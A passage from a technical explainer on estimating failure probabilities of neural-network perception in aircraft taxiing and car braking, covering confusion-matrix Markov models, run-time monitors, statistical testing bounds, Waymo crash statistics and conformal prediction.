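where α(s, y) is the matrix entry for true state s and estimate y. The result is a Markov chain with one extra state for failure, which the aircraft cannot leave. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities in such chains, then answers the PCTL query P=?[F(distance > 8 m)], which asks for the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the line.

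Pasareanu also gives a version with three distance cells, which is small enough to follow by hand. Its controller in effect has three commands, which lead to these moves. The three states not listed are mirror images of the last three rows.

| True state | Turn left | Hold course | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line, pointing straight | left side, nose left | no change | right side, nose right |
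| Right side, nose right | right side, pointing straight | failure | failure |
| Right side, pointing straight | on the line, nose left | no change | failure |
| On the line, nose left | failure | left side, nose left | on the line, pointing straight |

Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate leads to the right command with probability 0.9 in every state and to each of the other two commands with probability 0.05. An aircraft on the line fails only after at least two wrong commands. The first takes it to one side with its nose pointing outwards, and the second takes it off the taxiway. The probability of failure within two steps is therefore 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Repeating the calculation gives 4% within four steps and about 25% within 20. If the right command had probability 0.99, the probability of failure within 20 steps would be about 0.35%. Making wrong commands 10 times less likely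 therefore makes failure within 20 steps about 70 times less likely, because the aircraft usually has time to correct a single mistake.

Some wrong estimates do no harm because they lead to the same action as the correct estimate, but an accuracy score counts them the same as errors that change the action. When the aircraft is on the right with its nose to the right, the controller turns left for the correct estimate, but also for "right side, pointing straight" and "on the line, nose right". In Watson and colleagues' matrices, for dark images of an aircraft 1.6 to 4.8 metres left of the line and pointing straight, the network chose the correct cell 125 times and the cell "on the line, nose left" 765 times. Both estimates produce the correct right turn in the small model. But when the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight in the dark, the network classified it as turned left 621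 times and as straight only 499 times, and each of those 621 errors would cause a needless right turn.

### Checking the network while it runs

Pasareanu's team also modelled a run-time check meant to detect images that the network is likely to misread. They derived the check by searching for patterns of activity in TaxiNet's last layers that go with errors of more than 1 metre or 5°. One of the resulting rules combines eight conditions on individual units. The computer can test these conditions while it calculates the estimate, so the check takes almost no extra time.

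If an image fails the check, the system takes another. After a fixed number of failures in a row, it stops and hands over control, for example to the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. The team built new confusion matrices from only the images that passed, on which the network was more accurate. In the closed-loop model, the check reduced the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far, and the probability of handing over was very small.

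That last result depends on treating successive images as independent. If 17.9% of images fail the check, three independent images in a row all fail with probability 0.6%. But if an image fails because the taxiway is dark, the next one will probably fail too, and the system will hand over much more often than the model predicts. The extra handovers don't make the aircraft unsafe, but an airline would want to know about them.

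The team calculated failure probabilities for up to 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. They consider a short horizon sufficient because the system steers only between neighbouring waypoints. Confidence intervals took much longer to compute. The tool FACT calculates an interval for the failure probability from the counts in the matrix, but it could not go beyond four steps within two hours. In the illustrative chain, only about a sixth of the failures that occur within 20 steps occur in the first four, so a four-step interval provides little information about a whole taxi run.

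According to the team, Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities because the system was at an early stage. The matrices showed that TaxiNet performed best on the centre line, probably because most of its training images came from there, and Boeing was retraining the network in response.

### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson and colleagues split the same images into bright ones, with 91.25% heading accuracy, and dark ones, with 53.87%. They built a Markov chain for each condition and calculated the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps. They also built a chain from all the images together, which is equivalent to choosing the lighting independently at random at every step.

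The results depend on where the aircraft starts. In a "nominal" start, the aircraft is in the middle cell and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9. The remaining probability may fall on any starting state, and the researchers report the worst case. The table also includes a start within 4.8 metres of the line, at any heading, and a start on the far right, each with probability at least 0.9.

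| Light in the two stretches | Nominal start | Near the line | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The pooled figure is ten times the figure for an aircraft in bright light and slightly more than half the figure for one in the dark. If the aircraft starts near the line, failure is much more likely when the dark stretch comes first, probably because the network cannot first straighten a badly placed aircraft in good light.

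Most of the 0.030 comes from the 10% of aircraft that start badly. The far-right column implies that at least one starting cell has a failure probability of at least 0.215 over two bright stretches. A tenth of 0.215 is 0.0215, which leaves at most 0.0085 of the 0.030 for the other nine tenths. An aircraft that is certain to start in the middle cell and point straight therefore has at most about a 1% chance of failure in bright light. By the same reasoning, its chance of failure in the dark is between 50% and 54%, so a better starting position would barely help there.

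Pooling can also understate the risk. Suppose that in the small model the network always leads to the right command in bright light but leads to a wrong one 20% of the time in the dark, and that half of all runs are dark throughout. Over two steps, dark runs fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the average over all runs is 2%. A pooled matrix assigns a 10% chance of a wrong command to every step, which gives a failure probability of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The true risk is higher because the mistakes cluster in the dark runs, as they did for the two sensors in fog, and leave the aircraft no time to recover.

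The researchers applied the same method to a simulated small race car that senses the track walls with a laser scanner. The conditions were track shapes instead of lighting. From a nominal start, the worst-case failure probability was 0.338 over four left turns, 0.069 over four right turns and 0.00 over four straights. They conclude that running the car on a clockwise track may be acceptable, but that the car needs more work before it can run on an anticlockwise one.

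### When nobody knows the order of conditions

Clouds and lamps can alternate in any order on a real taxiway. Watson and colleagues therefore derived a rule that bounds the failure probability for every possible sequence. They first reduce each stretch to a summary, which gives the probability of failing and the probability of ending in each state, for every starting state. Their example has two states:

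| Start of the stretch | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Suppose the only thing known about the start is that neither state has a probability above 0.7. In the worst case, state 1 has a probability of 0.7, and the failure probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (Watson and colleagues give 0.15 as a bound for this example, which is too low.) Among the runs that survive the stretch, 58% are in state 1 and 42% in state 2. If state 2 has the starting probability of 0.7 instead, 37% of the surviving runs are in state 1 and 63% in state 2. The surviving runs therefore always meet the starting condition again, and the same bound applies to the next stretch. After k stretches, the probability of failure is at most 1 − (1 − 0.17)ᵏ, which is 43% for three stretches.

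With several kinds of stretch, the starting condition has to survive each kind, and the failure bound ε has to hold for each. The probability of failure over k stretches in any order is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The stretches don't have to be independent, because each bound applies to whatever distribution of positions the previous stretch leaves behind.

For TaxiNet, one condition works for both bright and dark stretches with ε = 0.306. It bounds the probability of failure at 0.518 for two stretches and 0.97 for ten. The bound applies only to aircraft that meet its starting condition, and a nominal start doesn't always meet it. From a nominal start, the probability of failure over two dark stretches can be 0.551, which exceeds the bound. For bright stretches alone, another condition has ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.10 for ten stretches.

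Computing the summaries for both TaxiNet conditions took about 80 seconds, after which the program could combine them in any order with almost no further computation. An ordinary model checker took 482 seconds to analyse a single sequence of 64 bright stretches.

### What the Markov chain assumes

The chain draws a new estimate at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current cell and the light, so it does not model runs of bad frames like those from the braking car's camera. If a wrong command follows another with probability 0.95, as in that example, the illustrative chain's probability of failing in two steps rises from 1% to 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%. Separate matrices for bright and dark images account for one source of this correlation, but the model still treats errors within a dark stretch as independent. Testers could check this assumption by recording sequences of images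 and comparing the lengths of error runs with those the matrix predicts.

The cells are also coarse. An aircraft 1.7 metres from the line and one 4.7 metres from it are in the same state, although the second is much closer to the edge. The probabilities in a row are averages over the positions in its cell that the test images include. Movement between cells is equally rough, since a single wrong turn in the small model takes an aircraft from the middle of the taxiway to one side. Watson and colleagues write that the computed probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt" and expect more accurate models to give lower ones. Coarse cells can also make the computed probabilities too low if the test images come mostly from the easier part of a cell.

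Zeros in the matrix cause a less visible problem. In the heading table, the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the chain gives this error a probability of zero. But by the rule from the last section, an error that never occurs in n independent trials could have a probability of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence. That limit is 0.14% for 2,101 images and 0.75% for a state with 400 images. At 0.75% per step, an aircraft that spent 40 steps in that state would have a 26% chance of making the unseen mistake at least once. The confidence intervals from 2023 don't include this uncertainty, because the team left unobserved transitions out of them as well. The race car's 0.00 on straights has the same weakness if it depends on errors that never occurred in the test data, which had 1,000 observations per state.

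More images for rare states would reduce this problem, and so would a proof that the network cannot make a particular mistake, which the 2023 paper suggests. An engineer who has neither can replace each zero with 3/n and recalculate the failure probability. If it hardly changes, the zeros don't matter.

### Making the abstraction conservative

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address the coarse cells and the limited data together. Their system is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and must stay more than 5 metres from it. At each step, a network reports whether it detects the obstacle, and the car brakes only if the network reports a detection. They build their model of the network in three steps.

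1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, they calculate an interval for the average detection probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, which ScenicProver also uses. By the union bound, 95% confidence in 42 intervals at once requires 99.88% for each.
3. They widen each interval, because the detection probability also changes within a bin. A smooth curve fitted to all the data gives an estimate of how much it changes.

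In one of their experiments, they set the detection probability themselves, as 1 / (1 + e^(0.1 × (d − 35))) at a distance of d metres. It falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40. If a bin covers these 10 metres and the interval for its average is 47% to 53%, the third step adds 24 percentage points on each side, so the model allows any detection probability from about 23% to 77%. A bin from 34 to 36 metres would need only 5 points on each side, but it would contain fewer images, so its interval would be wider before the third step.

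The result is a Markov model with intervals in place of single probabilities, a type that a later section covers. The model checker uses the least favourable values in those intervals. It also uses the worst case when the car's position within a cell leaves its next cell uncertain, a treatment the TaxiNet chains don't include.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method with the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. They collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches to a parked car at 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and 330 runs ended in a crash. For every bin width they tried, the calculated range of safety probabilities contained the measured probability. Without the third step, the range contained it only for narrow bins. When they used single estimates instead of intervals, as in the basic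 confusion-matrix method, it never did.

The theorem behind the method guarantees a conservative result with the chosen confidence only if the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true probability does. This condition largely held in the experiments, and its theory is left to future work.

Their intervals also treat the images as independent. Each approach produced about nine images per 5-metre bin, all of the same car from nearly the same place. If the network gives the same answer for all nine, a bin has 500 independent observations instead of about 4,300, and its interval should be almost three times as wide. The closed-loop model also draws each detection separately, so it doesn't account for the network failing to detect the obstacle for several frames in a row. The images came from a car at constant speed, whereas the braking car's nose dips. The method thus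 corrects for coarse bins and scarce data, but not for correlated errors or a change in conditions.

### Without trusting the matrix

A matrix is only as reliable as the images used to compute it, which may not represent what the aircraft will encounter. Pasareanu responds that the calculation describes an average case, and that the system should be safe at least in that case. The calculation therefore gives stronger grounds for rejecting a design than for accepting one. She suggests deliberately sampling rare events and adding a detector for unfamiliar images as another run-time check.

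She also describes a worst-case analysis of the same aircraft that starts without a matrix. The analysis allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and a program searches for the weakest condition on them that still keeps the aircraft safe. When the aircraft is on the right with its nose to the right, the condition allows three of the nine possible estimates, the three that make the controller turn left.

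Nobody can prove that TaxiNet always meets this condition, so a monitor checks it while the aircraft moves and stops the aircraft when an estimate violates it. The monitor has no access to the true position, but in the model the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine the movement, so the program can express the condition in terms of the estimates alone. A confusion matrix can still be used to predict how often the monitor will stop the aircraft, and Pasareanu's team calculated this for two networks, one more accurate than the other. If the matrix is wrong, the aircraft stops more or less often than expected, but it stays on the taxiway as long as the model of its movement is right.

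## Testing whether the threshold is met

The most direct evidence about a failure probability comes from running the whole system and counting failures. This method doesn't require cells, a confusion matrix or a model of the vehicle's movement, but it takes many runs, and more as the threshold gets stricter.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose a car fails in a fraction p of approaches, and testers draw n approaches independently from the mix of situations in the requirement. All n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is at most δ, at a confidence level of 1 − α, testers choose n so large that a car with p = δ would pass with probability at most α:

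(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − δ) ≈ ln(1/α) / δ.

Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 runs without a failure. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, which is where the 3/δ rule in earlier sections comes from. The braking car's requirement, 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, takes 29,956 approaches without a failure.

The formula also applies to existing tests. Lindemann and colleagues tested two steering networks, and each met a requirement in all 1,000 simulated runs. At 99% confidence, this means each network's failure probability is at most 0.46%, a bound about 46 times the limit for the braking car.

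The test protects the public well but is hard on the manufacturer, because a car that meets the requirement can easily fail it.

| True failure probability | Chance of 29,956 approaches without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (just acceptable) | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

A manufacturer who wants to pass on the first attempt needs either a car that fails about a tenth as often as the requirement allows or a test that permits some failures.

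The runs must also be independent draws, so successive frames from one drive don't count as separate runs. If the simulator and the network are both deterministic, replaying one simulated approach 30,000 times provides no more evidence than running it once.

### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. If k of n runs fail, the upper bound u on the failure probability is the value at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly α:

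Σ C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, with the sum running from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With k = 0 the sum has one term and the method reduces to the zero-failure test.

Suppose one of the 4,603 runs fails. The best single estimate of the failure probability is 1 in 4,603, or about 0.02%. The sum now has two terms, (1 − u)ⁿ and n × u × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹, and they add up to 0.01 when u is about 0.00144. At 99% confidence, the test therefore supports only the claim that the failure probability is at most about 1.44 in 1,000, which does not justify the claim of 1 in 1,000.

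| Failures permitted | Runs needed to support 1 in 1,000 at 99% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 4,600 |
| 1 | about 6,600 |
| 2 | about 8,400 |
| 3 | about 10,000 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Starting with the first row and moving down the table whenever a failure occurs invalidates the stated 99% confidence, even though each row is calculated correctly. Each row on its own gives a car that fails in exactly 1 run out of 1,000 a 1% chance of passing. If the tester can use any of the four rows, that chance rises to about 2.4%. If the tester keeps testing and adding rows indefinitely, the car is certain to pass, because random fluctuations will eventually make its record good enough.

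Discarding the record after each failure is worse. A car that fails in 1 run out of 1,000 needs 99,000 runs on average to produce 4,603 successes in a row, which takes little compute in a simulator.

Developers of learned components have a better reason to restart testing after a failure, since they usually retrain the network first. The retrained network is a new system, and Vin and colleagues note that training or fine-tuning a learned component can invalidate all earlier analysis, so the earlier successes no longer count. But the number of attempts still affects the chance of a false pass. If a team tests 20 versions that each fail in 1 run out of 1,000 on average, and each has a 1% chance of passing the test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

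A sequential test lets testers look at the results after every run without losing the statistical guarantee. For the braking car, they compare an unacceptable failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a good one of 1 in 50,000, and keep a score that starts at 1.

- After each success, multiply the score by 0.99998 / 0.9999, or about 1.00008.
- After each failure, divide it by 5, because failures are five times less likely in the good car.
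- Accept the car if the score reaches 20.

For a car at the unacceptable rate, the average score after the next run equals the current score. Such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so a car at or above the unacceptable rate passes with probability at most 5%, no matter when the testers check. But a car with no failures needs about 37,400 approaches to pass instead of 29,956, and each failure adds about 20,100.

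### One failure in a billion hours

For the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the zero-failure formula, with hours in place of runs, gives 4.6 billion failure-free hours at 99% confidence. A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 525,000 years. The fleet from the earlier example, 1,000 aircraft with 60,000 hours each, would provide 60 million hours in its whole operating life, a little over 1% of the hours needed.

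Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly confirm very low failure probabilities. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission implies an average of one failure in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies of the system on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They then examined two ways around the problem.

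One approach to testing whether the threshold is met was to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures. The trend implies that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the threshold, and that the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

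The other was to have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, a system that runs once a second has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, the probability can be as high as 10⁻². Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot confirm independence for more reliable programs either. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing would probably show no joint failure.

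Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a weaker requirement or give up on measuring compliance by experiment. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by another route. They describe the assessor's opinion of the failure rate as a probability distribution and update it with the test results. For an assessor who starts with no opinion, the probability that a system survives the next t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

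t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. An assessor can claim even odds of it surviving another billion hours only after observing a billion hours without failure.

An assessor with a strong prior opinion can claim more, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that opinion. In one example, 1,000 hours of testing support a median of a million hours to the first failure only if the assessor already believed in roughly that median. A good record of the development method is too weak a basis for such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it before them, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 92% for ten projects.

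Littlewood and Strigini consider 10⁻⁹ a reasonable requirement for an aircraft, given the size of a fleet, but they argue that nobody can establish it by testing alone. Neither paper shows that such requirements are meaningless.

### What driverless mileage shows

Road deaths are frequent enough to make a road test conceivable. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

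Ten years later, Waymo's robotaxi fleet has almost reached the first figure. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
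| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. For a count of 3, the exact 95% upper confidence bound is 7.75, or 13% of 58. So if the benchmark is right, the fleet's rate of serious crashes is very unlikely to be more than about an eighth of the human rate. The evidence is strong despite the small count because the difference is so large.

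The evidence on deaths alone is much thinner. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to separate fatal crashes from other serious ones. At the national human rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. If the fleet had none, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national figure, and a single death would raise the bound to 1.75. The national figure is also the wrong comparison because it includes motorways, while Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets.

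Showing that a failure rate is below a fixed threshold becomes easier as cars get safer. Kalra and Paddock write that better cars are harder to assess because failures become rarer, which is true of estimating the rate precisely. A fleet five times as safe as the average driver has a 75% chance of at most one death in 435 million miles, which would be enough to show at 95% confidence that it is safer than the average driver. Waymo added 50 million miles in the last quarter it reported, so it could reach a total of that many miles in less than a year.

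Outside researchers have confirmed the direction of Waymo's results on a smaller scale. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company.

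All of these comparisons use the average driver as the benchmark, which is a more lenient standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers alone. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average also includes old cars.

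The statistics also assume that the system and its use stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini, who identifies this assumption in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo's miles come from successive software releases and a changing set of streets, so the pooled rate describes the fleet's past performance and may not apply to the next release. The rate also does not apply to driving in snow, which is rare in the five cities.

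Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes, the type closest to the braking car's hazard, were only 48% below it (88 against 169). The rear-end count includes cases in which another vehicle hit the Waymo, so it doesn't measure the failure probability of the cars' own distance estimates. Waymo treats the mileage as a check after release and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

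### Simulated runs

A car needs its automatic braking only ten times a year, so collecting 29,956 approaches on the road would take about 3,000 car-years. A simulator can skip the driving in between and, at six seconds per approach, finish in 50 hours at normal speed. Butler and Finelli point out the same advantage for systems that rarely receive inputs. If inputs arrive once a month and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, a system that just meets their 10⁻⁹ requirement would fail after only 16 days of testing on average. They warn that most real-time systems get inputs too often for this to help.

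Statistical model checking tests an STL formula much as ScenicProver tests a contract. It counts the simulated runs that satisfy the formula, then uses Clopper–Pearson or a sequential test to bound the probability that the formula holds. The network can be of any size, but the bound again applies only to the simulated system.

Other methods try to learn more from each run by assuming more about the system. Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, assume that the system has a finite number of states and responds deterministically to a finite set of inputs. Their program collects input sequences that turn out to be safe, then tests which inputs it can change without making the sequence unsafe. It uses the results to count all the safe sequences.

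Their example is a coffee machine with four possible inputs and sequences of five steps. From 1,000 samples, the program found that 272 of the 1,024 possible sequences were safe, a probability of 0.27, but with only 45% confidence. By their formula, 95% confidence would take about 11,000 samples, roughly ten times the number of possible sequences. Simple random sampling would do better here, since 1,000 random sequences, 27% of them safe, give a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 percentage points. The calculation also treats all input sequences as equally likely, which would describe traffic poorly.

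### Making failures more frequent

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur in operation and then correcting for the difference. Each run gets a weight equal to its probability in operation divided by its probability in the test. The sum of the failed runs' weights, divided by the total number of runs, estimates the true failure probability.

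The earlier car with a 1.80-metre margin is a good case. Its distance error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, so it fails when the error exceeds six standard deviations, about once in a billion approaches. Estimating this to within 10% (one standard error) by ordinary simulation takes about 100 billion runs. Suppose the tester instead draws errors from a normal distribution centred on 1.80 metres. Half of the runs now fail. An error of z standard deviations has the weight

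e^(18 − 6z),

which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at the edge of failure and smaller beyond it. The weighted average is again about one in a billion, and about 700 runs are enough for the same precision.

The reduction in runs from importance sampling depends on knowing the natural distribution, because every weight is calculated from it. If rain doubles the standard deviation, the true failure probability is 1 in 740, but the 700 runs still produce an estimate of one in a billion with a small error bar.

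Reducing the number of simulation runs also depends on knowing where the failures are. If a car fails in 1 approach out of 100 in low sun and 1 in 100,000 otherwise, and low sun occurs in 0.5% of approaches, ordinary simulation needs about 1.7 million runs to estimate the overall failure rate to within 10%. Simulating low sun in half of the approaches reduces this only to about 565,000, because the runs must still include some of the rare failures in ordinary light. A tester who simulated almost nothing but low sun would probably miss those failures altogether, and the results would not reveal the omission.

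Importance splitting is an alternative when nobody can write down the weights. It divides a rare failure into stages, such as a gap falling below 5, 4, 3 and then 2 metres. The simulator restarts copies of the runs that reached each stage, and the tester multiplies the fractions that reach each successive stage. Four stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. This works only if small gaps usually precede smaller ones, and a network can suddenly fail to detect a vehicle without a small gap occurring first.

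### Adding earlier evidence

Assessors usually know something about a car before the test, from design reviews, component tests and experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can include such knowledge, but it requires a complete probability distribution over failure rates, which nobody can defend in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and others have developed, the assessor states only a single belief, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000", and the method assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

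Let θ be this prior confidence, ε the failure probability it refers to, and δ the larger one that the requirement permits. After n runs without a failure, the least favourable distribution puts all the favourable belief at ε, where success is least impressive, and all the rest just above δ, where a bad car is most likely to survive the test. The confidence that the car meets the requirement is then at least

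θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − δ)ⁿ].

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free approaches for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| No prior belief (zero-failure test) | 29,956 |

With a prior confidence of 90%, the assessor needs almost three quarters fewer runs than in the ordinary test. At 50%, the method needs more runs than that test, because it assumes the worst case for everything the assessor left unspecified. The two 95% figures also differ in meaning, since the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this particular car.

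The drawback is that someone has to justify the 90%. If the evidence supports only 50%, the same 8,300 approaches give 68% confidence. For a new kind of network, there may be no record of similar products that would support 90%.

The method is also subject to the limit for very small probabilities. An assessor who is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and wants 99% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁹, still needs about 2.7 billion failure-free hours. A million failure-free hours would barely raise the confidence above 90%.

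### Conformal prediction for STL requirements

The methods so far count successes and failures. Conformal prediction instead uses the size of the margin in each run to produce a bound for the next run, without assuming any shape for the distribution.

Testers can record the robustness degree of G₀₋₁₀(gap > 2 m) in K calibration runs, then carry out one new run under the same conditions. The robustness degree is the smallest gap in a run minus 2 metres. If the K + 1 runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each is equally likely to be the worst. The new run is therefore worse than all the others with probability at most 1 / (K + 1). With K = 99 this is 1%, so the new run's degree is at least the smallest degree in the calibration runs with probability at least 0.99. If that smallest degree is 0.4 metres, the gap in the new run stays at 2.4 metres or more, also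 with probability at least 0.99.

In general, testers give each run a score that is higher when the run is worse, here the robustness degree with its sign reversed. For a miss rate of δ, they sort the K scores from low to high and take the one at position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 98 runs and a miss rate of 1%, the position is 99, which does not exist, so the method can give no bound. This is why a 1% miss rate needs at least 99 runs. With 999 runs the position is 990, so the bound can ignore the nine worst runs and no longer depends on a single bad one.

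The same calculation can monitor a requirement while the car is driving. A predictor, which may itself be a neural network, uses the first seconds of an approach to forecast the final robustness degree. In calibration runs, the score is the forecast minus the actual degree. Suppose the 990th smallest of 999 scores is 0.7 metres. If the forecast for a new approach is 1.2 metres, the lower bound on the actual degree is 0.5 metres. If the forecast is 0.4 metres, the bound is −0.3 metres and the car should brake now. A poor predictor makes the scores larger and the bound more cautious, but the bound still holds with at least 99% probability.

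The guarantee needs far fewer runs than the zero-failure test because it promises less.

| Miss rate | Conformal bound | Zero-failure test, 95% confidence | Zero-failure test, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 runs | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 runs | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 runs | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The conformal 1% miss rate is an average over every set of calibration runs the testers might have collected, as well as over the next run. A particular team that collected 99 runs has one fixed bound, and that bound's true miss rate exceeds 1% for 37% of such teams, 2% for 14% and 3% for 5%. A regulator who wants to know about this car's bound rather than the average team's needs the larger numbers in the table.

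The guarantee also averages over situations. Probably none of 99 ordinary approaches will be in low sun, and all of the permitted misses may occur in that condition. Engineers can calibrate separately for low sun, but this takes another 99 runs in low sun.

The monitor wrongly reports a safe outcome in at most 1% of all approaches. But if it reports a safe outcome in only 5% of approaches, up to a fifth of those reports could be wrong.

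Ninety-nine frames from one drive are not exchangeable with a frame from tomorrow's drive. A car that brakes harder because of the monitor also produces runs unlike those used for calibration. Some conformal methods account for such shifts. These methods widen the bound by an amount that depends on how large a shift the engineer allows for.

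## Allowing for a wrong model in the bound

With a 0.93-metre margin, the braking car fails in about 1 approach in 1,000 if its distance errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the standard deviation is really 0.4 metres, the margin covers only 2.3 standard deviations instead of 3.1, and the car fails in about 1 approach in 100, ten times the calculated rate.

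Engineers can allow for a wrong model by replacing it with a set of models and requiring the bound to hold for the worst one. Methods differ in which models they put in the set, and therefore in how much margin they use up.

### Few data, the wrong shape and changed conditions

The first kind of error comes from estimating a parameter from few data. Suppose engineers measure the camera's error a number of times, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The true standard deviation could be larger. For normally distributed errors, the table shows the largest value consistent with the data at 95% confidence and its effect on the margin.

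| Measured errors | Largest plausible standard deviation | Failure probability with the 0.93 m margin | Margin needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 m | 1 in 80 | 1.27 m |
| 100 | 0.34 m | 1 in 300 | 1.05 m |
| 1,000 | 0.31 m | 1 in 700 | 0.96 m |

This problem is cheap to fix, because a thousand measurements add only 3 centimetres to the margin.

The second kind is the wrong family of distributions, where the standard deviation may be right but large errors are far more common than a normal distribution predicts. A thousand measurements reveal little about this, because a normal distribution puts only about one of them beyond 3.1 standard deviations, too few to show the shape of the tail.

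The third kind arises when conditions change after the tests. For example, the manufacturer starts selling the car in a rainier country, or the lens gets scratched. Khan and colleagues list payload, wear and a draining battery among the things that change a system's parameters over time. More data from the old conditions do not help, because they only describe those conditions more precisely.

### What the mean and standard deviation guarantee

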